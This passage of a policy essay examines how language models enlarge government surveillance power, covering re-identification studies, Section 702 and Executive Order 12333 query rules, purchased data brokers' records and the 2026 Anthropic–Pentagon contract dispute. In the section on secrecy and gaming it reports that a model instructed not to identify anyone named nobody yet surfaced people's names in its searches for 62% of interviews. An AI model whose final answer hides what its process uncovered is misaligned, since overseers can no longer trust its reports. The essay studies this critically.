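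They also ran a larger test, in which models matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With settings that kept 99% of the answers correct, the models found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. The models did worse when they had less information. In a test of linking two sets of film comments by the same Reddit user, with 90% of the answers correct, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

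Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used a different way to check answers. They generated 822 fictional interviews from the public details of real people who had answered questions on Reddit, then removed the names. They tested fifteen set-ups of language models, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had learned in training.

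Success rates on real interviews are much lower when nobody selects the easy ones. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53. The people in the 822 fictional interviews had all put a lot about themselves online, so the 48% rate doesn't represent the risk to an average person. But an agency that can search everyone doesn't need a high success rate. At 3.4%, a search of a million anonymous accounts would identify 34,000 people.

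It would also accuse some of the wrong people. In six of Wen and Li's set-ups, only 18% to 45% of the names the models proposed were correct. Among the names in which a model expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. That is accurate enough for a lead but not for an arrest. If an agency obtained 34,000 names at 95% accuracy, 1,700 would identify the wrong person.

An overseer could use a fixed test of this kind to track models' ability to make inferences over time. On a sample of 143 of the fictional interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The sample included only interviews that at least one model had already solved, and GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model, so the gap does not reflect progress alone. Still, if an agency's inspector ran each new model on the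 same test, the scores would show growth that the statute and budget would not.

### Secrecy and gaming

Bankston and Soltani could do their calculations because government pay scales, a tracking company's price list and phone company fees that the ACLU had obtained were public. For the number of agents in a team, they partly relied on an anonymous former FBI agent. Outsiders have no similar figures for a classified system. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) noted that even the official wiretap figures, which Congress requires, leave out taps that the NSA and others conduct without a warrant for foreign intelligence. Only 804 of the 1,735 wiretaps in the 2025 figures came with cost data. A Federal Judicial Center study quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* warned that every county prosecutor might interpret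 the reporting form differently.

An agency can also make a power's growth look smaller by choosing what to compare it with. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the last generation of technology. If an agency upgrades twice and each upgrade cuts costs fivefold, neither upgrade reaches the tenfold mark, although together they cut costs by a factor of 25. Using a fixed base year avoids this problem, but it also makes tenfold falls more common, which matters to anyone writing such a measure into a statute.

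Counting only a system's final answers can also hide growth. When Wen and Li repeated their test with an instruction not to identify anyone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody. But its searches still turned up the person's name for 62% of the interviews, and it described the identifying evidence in nearly every case. An agency with such a system could truthfully report that it had identified no one, and an inspector would need to see the search logs to know how close the system had come to identifying people.

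### The case that machines intrude less

Automation could reduce intrusion. If software reads the messages and discards the innocent ones, officials never see those messages and cannot gossip about them. In the message example, officials look at 900,000 messages instead of 900 million. The government made a similar argument about stored call records in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

Whether the argument works depends on what the agency would have done without the model. Agents on a wiretap now listen to family conversations while waiting for a drug deal. If software did that listening, fewer people would overhear private matters. But no agency was going to pay $60 million to have staff read a million people's messages. The ten analysts in the earlier hypothetical read only a few thousand a year, so if the model flagged 900,000 messages for them, officials would see far more than before. An overseer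 can determine whether a particular system increases what officials see by counting how many innocent people's messages they opened before and after it was introduced.

That count would still miss some harms. For example, people may behave differently if they know a machine is watching. The essay *What does privacy mean now* argues that people who feel observed by something that seems conscious act in private as if they were in public. Keeping the system secret avoids this harm, but then nobody outside can object to the system's errors.

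### What the targets gained

Technology has also helped people under surveillance, above all through encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* explains that many companies offering encryption do not hold the keys, so they may be unable to unlock messages even for police with a warrant.

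Police wiretaps encounter encryption far more often than they did in 2015. That year police met it in seven state and six federal wiretaps, and failed to decrypt eleven of the thirteen, according to Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). Those thirteen were 0.3% of the year's 4,148 wiretaps. In 2025 police met encryption in 525 of 1,735 wiretaps, or 30%, and could not read the messages in 486. Encryption's true effect may be larger. The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015) quotes an FBI official as saying that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption often don't pursue a wiretap at all. That might help explain why the number of wiretaps has fallen by 58% since 2015, though the fall has other causes, such as changed enforcement priorities.

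Targets can use AI too. When Wen and Li had a model replace identifying details in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones, average success fell from 75% to 34%. Masking names alone, the usual method, reduced it only to 62%.

A measure of a power's net growth has to subtract what the agency has lost, for example to encryption. Courts must also count these losses if they follow equilibrium adjustment, the theory that they should tighten or loosen Fourth Amendment limits as technology favours the government or the people it investigates. But the gains and losses often involve different data and different people. Encryption protects the content of a message between two phones, but not public posts, bank records or the location data that a phone company keeps, all of which AI makes more revealing. A careful trafficker may now be out of reach of a wiretap, while someone who never thought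 about surveillance has become easier to investigate. An overseer should therefore record separately, for each kind of data, what the agency could read, whom it could reach and how often it was wrong, both in the base year and now.

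## Foreign intelligence: Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

American intelligence agencies store far more foreign messages than their staff can read, and many of those messages are to or from Americans. By 2011, according to an official estimate in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, one part of Section 702 surveillance was collecting almost 250 million emails a year. If the emails averaged 100 words, about 640 people would have to work full-time to read a year's worth. At GPT-6 Luna's price, a language model could read them for about $3,300.

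The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that Section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance for up to a year at a time, once the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) has approved the agencies' procedures. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continues under the court's earlier approval.

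### Choosing targets and collecting their messages

NSA analysts may target only foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad. If analysts can't confirm a person's nationality, the procedures allow them to presume the person is foreign. They must also expect the target to have or communicate foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) noted that this assessment must be "particularized and fact-based" and that analysts must explain it in writing. The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision, and analysts stop collecting from a target who turns out to provide no foreign intelligence.

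These rules don't cap the number of targets, but the work of explaining each one limits it. If each explanation took an hour to research and write, 350,000 of them would occupy about 135 analysts for a year. A model could draft them all within days. The Justice Department would then have to hire more reviewers, review less carefully or use a model itself. The court could still insist on the "analytic judgment" that the procedures call for, which an official who merely signs a model's draft has arguably not exercised.

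The number of Section 702 targets approached 350,000 in 2025, according to Just Security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the rise as consistent with those in earlier annual reports. Nobody outside the government can tell whether AI contributed, but at least one other cause is known. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international drug trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected the government's first application to use this power in February 2025, then approved a drug-trafficking programme that April, so any targets added under that programme result from the change in the law.

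After an analyst chooses a target, the NSA collects messages to and from the target's email address or phone number. It takes some from the cables that carry internet traffic and others from companies such as Google. A language model changes little at this step, because the agencies already collect everything the target sends or receives. But each new target brings in messages from any Americans in touch with that person. The NSA has refused to estimate how many American communications it holds, so if AI doubled the number of targets, the public would not learn how many more Americans were affected.

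### Keeping messages and masking names

Minimisation procedures limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans. Agencies are supposed to delete irrelevant information about Americans once they discover it, but they can discover it only by examining the messages. A model could find such messages on the day they arrive, when they might otherwise stay in storage for up to five years. Whether agencies would then keep less depends on what they ask the model to look for. Just Security expects analysts to mark more messages as potentially valuable. An analyst who sees nothing useful in a message may still keep it in case a model later finds a connection. Just Security also warns that a model could mass-produce the written justifications for keeping data longer.

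When an agency circulates a report, it usually replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must request it from the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs it and logs the decision. The procedure works well when the rest of the report doesn't reveal who the person is. But a model that reads many reports together could work out the name from a job, a city and a few dates, without anyone making a request. The experiments on anonymous interviews and forum accounts make this plausible, though none of them used intelligence reports.

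The NSA's 2023 minimisation procedures exempt "activities necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that handle Section 702 data. This plainly lets engineers test a database. A lawyer might argue that it also lets them train a language model on the messages. Since models can memorise parts of their training data, the model might retain details of a message after the agency had deleted it. No public document shows that the NSA has done this. A drafter could settle the question by adding that "create" does not include training a model on Americans' messages.

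### When machine reading is not a query

Before analysts search the stored messages, they must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose search terms that are not too broad and record a factual justification. If a term identifies an American, agencies must also keep a record of it, and NSA analysts need approval from the agency's lawyers. The FBI needs prior approval to search for American politicians, journalists and religious organisations, among others.

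All of these rules apply to a "query", which Section 702 defines as the use of terms to retrieve information, with no exception for work done by machines. In 2023 the NSA added such an exception to its own procedures. It said that "processing" is not querying, and defined processing to include "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the collected information. An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if the machine itself produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, analysis or prevention.

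The FISC approved the change, reasoning that a query is essentially retrieval and that Congress wrote the query rules to protect Americans from unreasonable intrusions on their privacy. In the court's view, an intrusion happens when the government inspects or uses a message, whether a person or an algorithm does so. Until then, the court reasoned, the machine has only made the message searchable for an analyst. The same ruling approved a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger one. Analysts still had to submit ordinary queries to see the smaller datasets, which were less likely than the larger one to contain Americans' information.

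The court also considered the change under the Fourth Amendment. It found machine processing minimally intrusive compared with a person reading the messages, and thought it might even improve privacy. Weighing this minor intrusion against the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence, the court found the processing reasonable.

ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) defines processing as making information intelligible or organising it, for instance by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. Much of this is routine, since no one can search raw internet traffic until software has decoded and sorted it. But "labelling" covers both tagging a message as Arabic and tagging its author as someone who seems to sympathise with a banned group. A model has to analyse the message's meaning to apply the second tag, yet both count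 as processing until somebody retrieves or uses the result.

In April 2024 the FISC considered a CIA system that processes Section 702 data as soon as it arrives. Analysts choose whether to use the system when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to their search terms. ODNI (2024) described it as a way to make processing more efficient without a query. It was meant to help staff "review large volumes of information efficiently", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The court again held that the system's processing was not a query, although the CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, had no exception for processing.

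The CIA ruling is the clearest documented case of silent expansion in this field. The NSA had reworded its procedures, which gave the court a text to examine. The CIA's query procedures dated from 2019, and the government proposed no change to them in 2024, but the court extended its 2023 reading of "query" to cover the CIA's new tool. This extension appeared in neither the statute nor the CIA's procedures, and people outside the government learned of it only because ODNI published a redacted version of the opinion seven months later.

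### How a search finds someone nobody named

A traditional search engine works much like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it keeps a list of the documents that contain it. When someone searches for "protest", the engine ranks the documents on that word's list and returns them.

Semantic search adds a second index, which holds an embedding for each document. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Two texts can have similar embeddings even if they share no words. The software ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the question's, then usually combines these results with those from the keyword search.

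One common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question **q** and a document **d**, it equals (**q** · **d**) ÷ (|**q**| × |**d**|). The top part adds up the products of the numbers in matching positions, and dividing by the bottom part removes the effect of each embedding's size. A result near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means they have little to do with each other.

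In the invented example below, each embedding has only three numbers, which stand for how much a text concerns public gatherings, instructions and food. The numbers in real embeddings are rarely this easy to interpret.

| Text | Gatherings | Instructions | Food | Closeness to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "Who is organising the protest?" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| "Be at the square by noon. I'll bring the banners." | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
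| "I must protest about the soup." | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

A keyword search for "protest" might find only a message complaining about soup, while a semantic search would put a message about banners first, even though it never uses the word. If an American sent the banner message to a friend abroad who is a surveillance target, the analyst gets the American's words without having typed a name.

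The analyst's question is still a query, so it needs a foreign intelligence purpose and a justification. But it contains no term that identifies an American, so it does not require the lawyers' approval or the record of Americans' names. Just Security adds that a model can write and refine its own search terms, or have an AI agent run them, which would make it harder for an auditor to reconstruct why a particular American's message came up.

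### What the public record shows about AI

The public parts of the FISC's rulings show that the NSA and the CIA had approval for automated processing, but not that either agency used a language model. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* compares the CIA's tool to a modern search engine because the tool processes data on arrival, then returns related material when someone queries it. The comparison is a reasonable guess, but an ordinary keyword index would also fit that description.

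There is better evidence that the government wants to use language models on intelligence data in general. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, requires intelligence work that handles private information to comply with Executive Order 12333 and the surveillance statute that contains Section 702. The contract shows that the parties expected the models to handle such data, but not that a model has read any Section 702 message. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes the terms in a list of questions for Congress. One question is whether the FISC has received a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme, which outsiders cannot check.

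### The case for regulating only what people see

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends the court's approach with a principle of "human observability", which builds on work by the legal scholar Orin Kerr. It argues that information can't harm anyone's privacy while it stays inside an automated system, because nobody can see it or act on it. The law should therefore focus on when information leaves the system, which can happen when an analyst reads it or when the system acts on it. The FISC gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list, which would affect that person even if no official had read the information.

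Under this principle, regulators don't need to understand how a model works, only what goes in and what comes out. It also avoids absurd results, since a rule against all machine reading would forbid spam filters and translation. The court's version still restricts AI, because a system that retrieved and analysed messages by itself would be making queries, and each would need a justification beforehand. The note argues that current AI probably can't supply one without first looking at the protected data, which leaves people in charge of every search.

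That last argument is weak. An analyst justifies a search using facts from outside the database, such as a tip or a foreign agency's report. A model with access to the same case file could write the same justification before it searched. The barrier is the work of writing reasons, which AI reduces. An agency could also argue that a model's reasons satisfy the rule as well as a person's.

The principle also does not account for how much the machine has condensed before it returns a result. Suppose an analyst asks which people in the database are sympathetic to a foreign government. A keyword index returns a pile of messages, of which the analyst has time to read perhaps fifty. If a model has already read and labelled everything, one query can return a ranked list of ten thousand people. Under the court's reasoning, each search is a single query, and the model's earlier reading is only processing.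 The requirement that search terms not be too broad might stop the second search, but the agencies wrote that rule with words and names in mind. A drafter who likes the observability principle could strengthen it by limiting how many people's messages the answer to a query may draw on.

Just Security takes the opposite view of the safeguards as a whole, arguing that a model can evade limits on access to particular Americans' information by accessing all Americans' information. It calls on Congress to make agencies show that their limits on retention, masking and querying still work when models are in use. The two positions differ mainly over when harm begins. The court was right to treat processing as nearly harmless if harm begins only when somebody sees or uses the result, but the query rules come too late if it begins once the government can know something about everyone at will. The FISC's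 reasoning depends on the machine's output being hard to misuse, and the FBI's record makes that difficult to assume.

### What the official counts leave out

The FBI has searched Section 702 data for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The official number of FBI searches for Americans has fallen sharply since those abuses became public. FEDagent's *FBI Use of FISA Database for U.S. Surveillance Drops while CIA’s Rises* gives the figures up to 2024, and Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025.

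| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | Known gaps in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 120,000 | |
| 2023 | 57,000 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches made with a "filtering" tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Reportedly leaves out searches made with a similar tool |

ODNI credits tighter rules for the drop in 2024, including one that made agents write a justification before searching for an American. Until late 2023, the FBI had required the justification only when an agent wanted to look at the results. In the year after the change, the count fell by 90%. The FBI also introduced new training and required a lawyer's approval for batch searches at around the same time, so the justification can't explain the whole drop. Still, the episode suggests that a small chore can restrain officials a great deal. If the FBI let a model write the justification, much of that restraint would be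 lost even though the rule remained in place.

Some of the fall in searches for Americans may not have been real. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered that an FBI filtering tool let agents search Section 702 data for Americans without the searches being counted or audited. Agents also did not record their reasons or get the required approvals. The Brennan Center concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 probably can't be known. The Justice Department told the FISC that it had deactivated the tool in early 2025, but the problem apparently continued. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a FISC judge renewed the programme but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the query rules,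 according to government talking points described by The American Prospect (2026).

The opinion is still secret. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding it, and EPIC, a privacy group, is suing to obtain it. Nothing public indicates that the filters use AI, but they show that agencies can search for an American with software that nobody has classed as a search tool. Those searches are missing from the official count. AI will offer many more tools that are hard to classify.

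Even an accurate count of searches for named Americans would miss most of what a language model adds. It leaves out questions about a topic that turn up an American's messages, and all the machine reading that the FISC calls processing. It also counts a search that returns three emails the same as one that returns a model's summary of three thousand. The reported number could therefore stay at 7,413 for years while agencies learned far more about Americans. A better count would cover the Americans whose messages an agency's staff or software displayed, summarised or acted on, whether or not anyone searched for them by name.

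### Whether a search needs its own justification in court

In 2011 the FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, on terrorism charges. He pleaded guilty, then withdrew the plea after prosecutors disclosed that some of the evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that collecting his messages was lawful, but that searching them later was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself.

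The court relied partly on earlier cases in which police who had lawfully seized a phone or computer still needed a warrant to search it. It also worried about scale. An officer on a wiretap who overhears a stranger confess to a crime hears it at once, during a lawful search, whereas Section 702 messages may sit in a database for years until somebody searches for a particular American. With so much data available on request, the judges wrote, the programme "begins to look more like a dragnet".

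They sent the case back to the trial court in Brooklyn. In December 2024 Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that searches for Americans generally need a warrant and that the government had violated Hasbajrami's rights. Just Security's *The Dangerous Foreign Intelligence Exception Loophole in the Hasbajrami Decision* calls her the first judge to apply the warrant requirement to such searches. It also warns that she left the government an easy way to avoid the requirement. She accepted that officials can search without a warrant if the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would have hindered them. The government lost on the second point because it offered no argument, and its lawyers can easily offer one next time.

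The FISC assesses the programme as a whole and has repeatedly refused to treat a search as a separate event. It finds that the rules on targeting, minimisation and querying together protect Americans well enough to make individual searches reasonable. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* favours this reasoning, arguing that a seized phone can reveal almost everything about its owner's life, whereas Section 702 data contains only what an American said to foreign intelligence targets.

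The disagreement between the FISC and the Second Circuit matters more as models improve. Because the FISC's conclusion depends on the combined strength of the safeguards, a model that weakens several of them at once also weakens the legal case for searching without a warrant. The court would have to reassess the whole programme, but it can do so only if the government tells it what the model does. The Second Circuit's approach would let a defendant challenge a particular search if prosecutors disclosed it. Neither approach covers what a model reads before a search. If that reading counts only as processing, agencies could still have a model read and label everyone's messages first, even if a judge or statute required a warrant for every search for an American. They might also not need a warrant for a question that named no American.

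### Executive Order 12333

Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12333, the main authority for collecting intelligence abroad, in 1981. It has no expiry date, so Congress never has to vote on renewing it. No court approves the procedures under it, and the agencies don't publish yearly counts of targets or searches. Most of what the public knows about it comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked and from what senators have got the government to disclose.

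The order also allows bulk collection, in which an agency collects everything from a source without first choosing whom to target. According to Just Security, agencies may do this "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations". Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. Just Security considers it almost certain that agencies collect far more under the order than under Section 702.

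A programme like SOMALGET was limited largely by how much analysts could listen to. Suppose a country has 400,000 people who each spend five minutes a day on the phone. Thirty days of recordings would last a million hours, and the agency would need about 4,600 people to listen to them before they expired. In practice, analysts could listen only to calls they already had a reason to pick out. Once software has transcribed the recordings, Luna could read all 12 billion tokens for about $1,200. The 30-day limit would still apply to the recordings, but perhaps not to the model's notes on them.

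Some written rules protect Americans. To target an American under the order, an agency needs the Attorney General to find probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent, and it must use the least intrusive collection method it can. The agencies also have rules on retention, masking and searching that resemble those under Section 702. But the executive branch alone writes and enforces these rules, and some are much looser than Section 702's. When the FBI searches data collected under the order for information about Americans, no specific query rules apply, only a general requirement that it have a "valid purpose" and comply with the law.

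Agencies do not need a court's approval to use AI on data collected under Executive Order 12333, so there is no public record comparable to the FISC's 2023 and 2024 rulings. A judge reviewed the NSA's processing exception under Section 702 and required that a person start each query, and a redacted version of the ruling was released. An agency could connect a language model to its 12333 data after consulting only its own lawyers. This authority is therefore the most exposed to undisclosed expansion and the hardest to audit, though there is less evidence that it has expanded.

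The NSA can collect an American's email to a friend abroad under either Section 702 or Executive Order 12333, depending on where it intercepts the message. If Congress tightened only Section 702, a model could still read the copy that the agency had collected overseas under the order. A drafter can avoid that gap by writing a rule that covers what the agency does with Americans' messages, whichever authority it used to collect them.

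## Data the government buys, and the phrase "any lawful use"

Government agencies can buy Americans' location histories, browsing records and other data instead of intercepting them. The sellers are data brokers, companies that gather personal details from apps, websites and public files. Officials call this data commercially available information, and they buy it without a warrant or subpoena.

### Why a purchase needs no warrant

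In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court dealt with an order that forced a phone company to hand over location records. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies argue the warrant requirement covers only such compulsion. If an app developer willingly sells similar records, the government compels no one and acts like any other customer. In June 2026, the Court extended the protection to shorter periods of location history in *Chatrie v. United States*, but that case also concerned compulsion.

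This position has some logic, because an advertiser or a foreign spy service can buy the same records, and it may seem odd to forbid only the American government from doing so. But the government can arrest people, which an advertiser can't do. The seller's consent also differs from that of the phone's owner, who may have accepted an app's terms without reading them.

The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not revealed how much. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and members of Congress. Motherboard reported in 2020 that U.S. Special Operations Command paid for location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives smartphone location data that covers devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for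 a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, the records sometimes include people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

Intelligence officials have conceded that this is risky. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that the data for sale covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

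### How harmless records become a profile

Few of these records reveal much alone. The invented ones below concern a nurse.

| Record | What it shows alone | What it adds to a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Location data from a weather app, under an advertising number | A phone spends its nights at 14 Elm Street | The owner's home |
| Public property register | Ana Ruiz owns 14 Elm Street | A probable name |
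| More location data under the same number | The phone went to a cancer clinic twice in May | Her health |
| Browsing records under the same number | Somebody looked up trains to a protest | Her politics |
| Forum posts under a false name | A nurse complains about 5 a.m. starts and her managers | Her view of her employer, because the phone reaches a hospital at 5 a.m. on the days she mentions |

Ordinary software can join the first four records because they share an address or an advertising number. Intelligence agencies were doing this with tools such as Palantir's Gotham long before language models existed, and they call the result a "pattern of life". The forum posts share no identifier with the other records. To connect them, software has to interpret what the nurse wrote, which language models can do, as the experiments on anonymous interviews and forum accounts showed. Every step can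 go wrong; for example, the phone might belong to a tenant of Ruiz's.

An analyst can also start from a trait and look for people who have it. Just Security gives the example of asking a model who in a dataset is likely to take part in a protest against immigration enforcement, or to organise an anti-abortion rally. Suppose the dataset covers ten million people, of whom 1,000 are organisers, and the model correctly classifies 99% of the organisers and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. An official who fears blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one may treat everyone flagged as a suspect.

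During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups and anti-war protesters, and they kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. If an agency today had bought 100,000 tokens of records on each of 100,000 people, GPT-6 Luna could read them all for about $1,000.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a public contract dispute arose over whether the military could use AI this way. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had begun using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

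In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but said that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He also said that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct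 private industry, to force the company to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

On 27 February Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave those already using it six months to phase it out. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude. Hegseth made the formal finding against Anthropic on 3 March.

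Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She found that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery. The government had also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models, so it could rely only on its distrust of the company.

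On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work. The majority held that Anthropic's motives made no difference. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage rather than "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that a contractor had disclosed.

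On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

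The Pentagon has found other suppliers. OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The parties later amended the contract, which OpenAI says bans mass domestic surveillance. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX.

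### Whether the law already forbids it

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary, because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei answered that some of this surveillance is legal, but only because the law has not kept up with AI. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) agreed with him on this point in a brief to the appeals court, arguing that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance.

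Both statements can be true, because the two men meant different things by surveillance. The Pentagon does not count its purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance, while Amodei named them as his main example. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, adds that officials reserve the phrase for searching databases en masse and use milder words for building them. The post sharply criticizes OpenAI's contract but accepts that the law heavily restricts what the government may do to Americans at home. An agency needs a court's permission, for example, to wiretap an American suspected of spying. The gap is in what an agency may do with records it has bought, and on that point the Pentagon's critics have the stronger argument. A contractual ban on "surveillance" would close the gap only if the wording covered purchased data.

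### How a contract inherits silent expansion

A contract that permits "any lawful use" adds no limits to those already in the law, so if the law doesn't restrict what an agency infers from records it buys, the contract doesn't either.

The public argument about OpenAI's contract was mostly about what would happen if the law changed. OpenAI said the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen its limits. Astral Codex Ten doubted this. It consulted a national security lawyer and cited Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who was confident that the published wording would not tie the contract to today's law. The Pentagon can't change a statute, but it can rewrite its own policies at any time.

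Even if OpenAI is right that its contract fixes the law as it stood on the day of signing, the government's power would still grow as the model changes. At five seconds a record, people would need about 139 million hours to read the 100 billion records added to the database each day. At 20 tokens a record, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would have cost $2 million a day in June 2026, or $730 million a year. By autumn, its successor could do the job for a tenth of that. The real bill would be lower, because an agency would normally discard most of the records with ordinary software first. Within a few months, a use the contract already permitted went from very expensive to fairly cheap, without any new agreement.

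Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In the court's view, each upgrade gives the vendor another chance to restrict the military. Upgrades also expand what a fixed phrase such as "any lawful use" permits the military to do.

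A drafter could avoid much of this by naming the data and the act instead of referring to the law. A clause might, for example, forbid using the model "to profile a person in the United States from purchased records, unless a court order names that person". That limit would stay the same as the model improved. But it would also stop the military from searching purchased records for a foreign agent in the United States whose name it does not yet know.

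### Whether a vendor can stand in for Congress

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. Amodei is unelected, and by the same reasoning a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether his company approves. The Pentagon said it began to worry about this after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

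Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon could choose contractors who shared its outlook, which narrows the disagreement. When a company declines to sell a service for one purpose, the government can still buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon has done, or build its own. Punishing the refusal goes further than choosing another supplier. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

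The democratic objection also applies to the Pentagon. Congress never voted to let the military use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. It wrote rules about compelling records at a time when nobody could do much with other data. If elected officials should decide the question, the decision belongs in a statute rather than in a supplier's terms or a department's standard contract.

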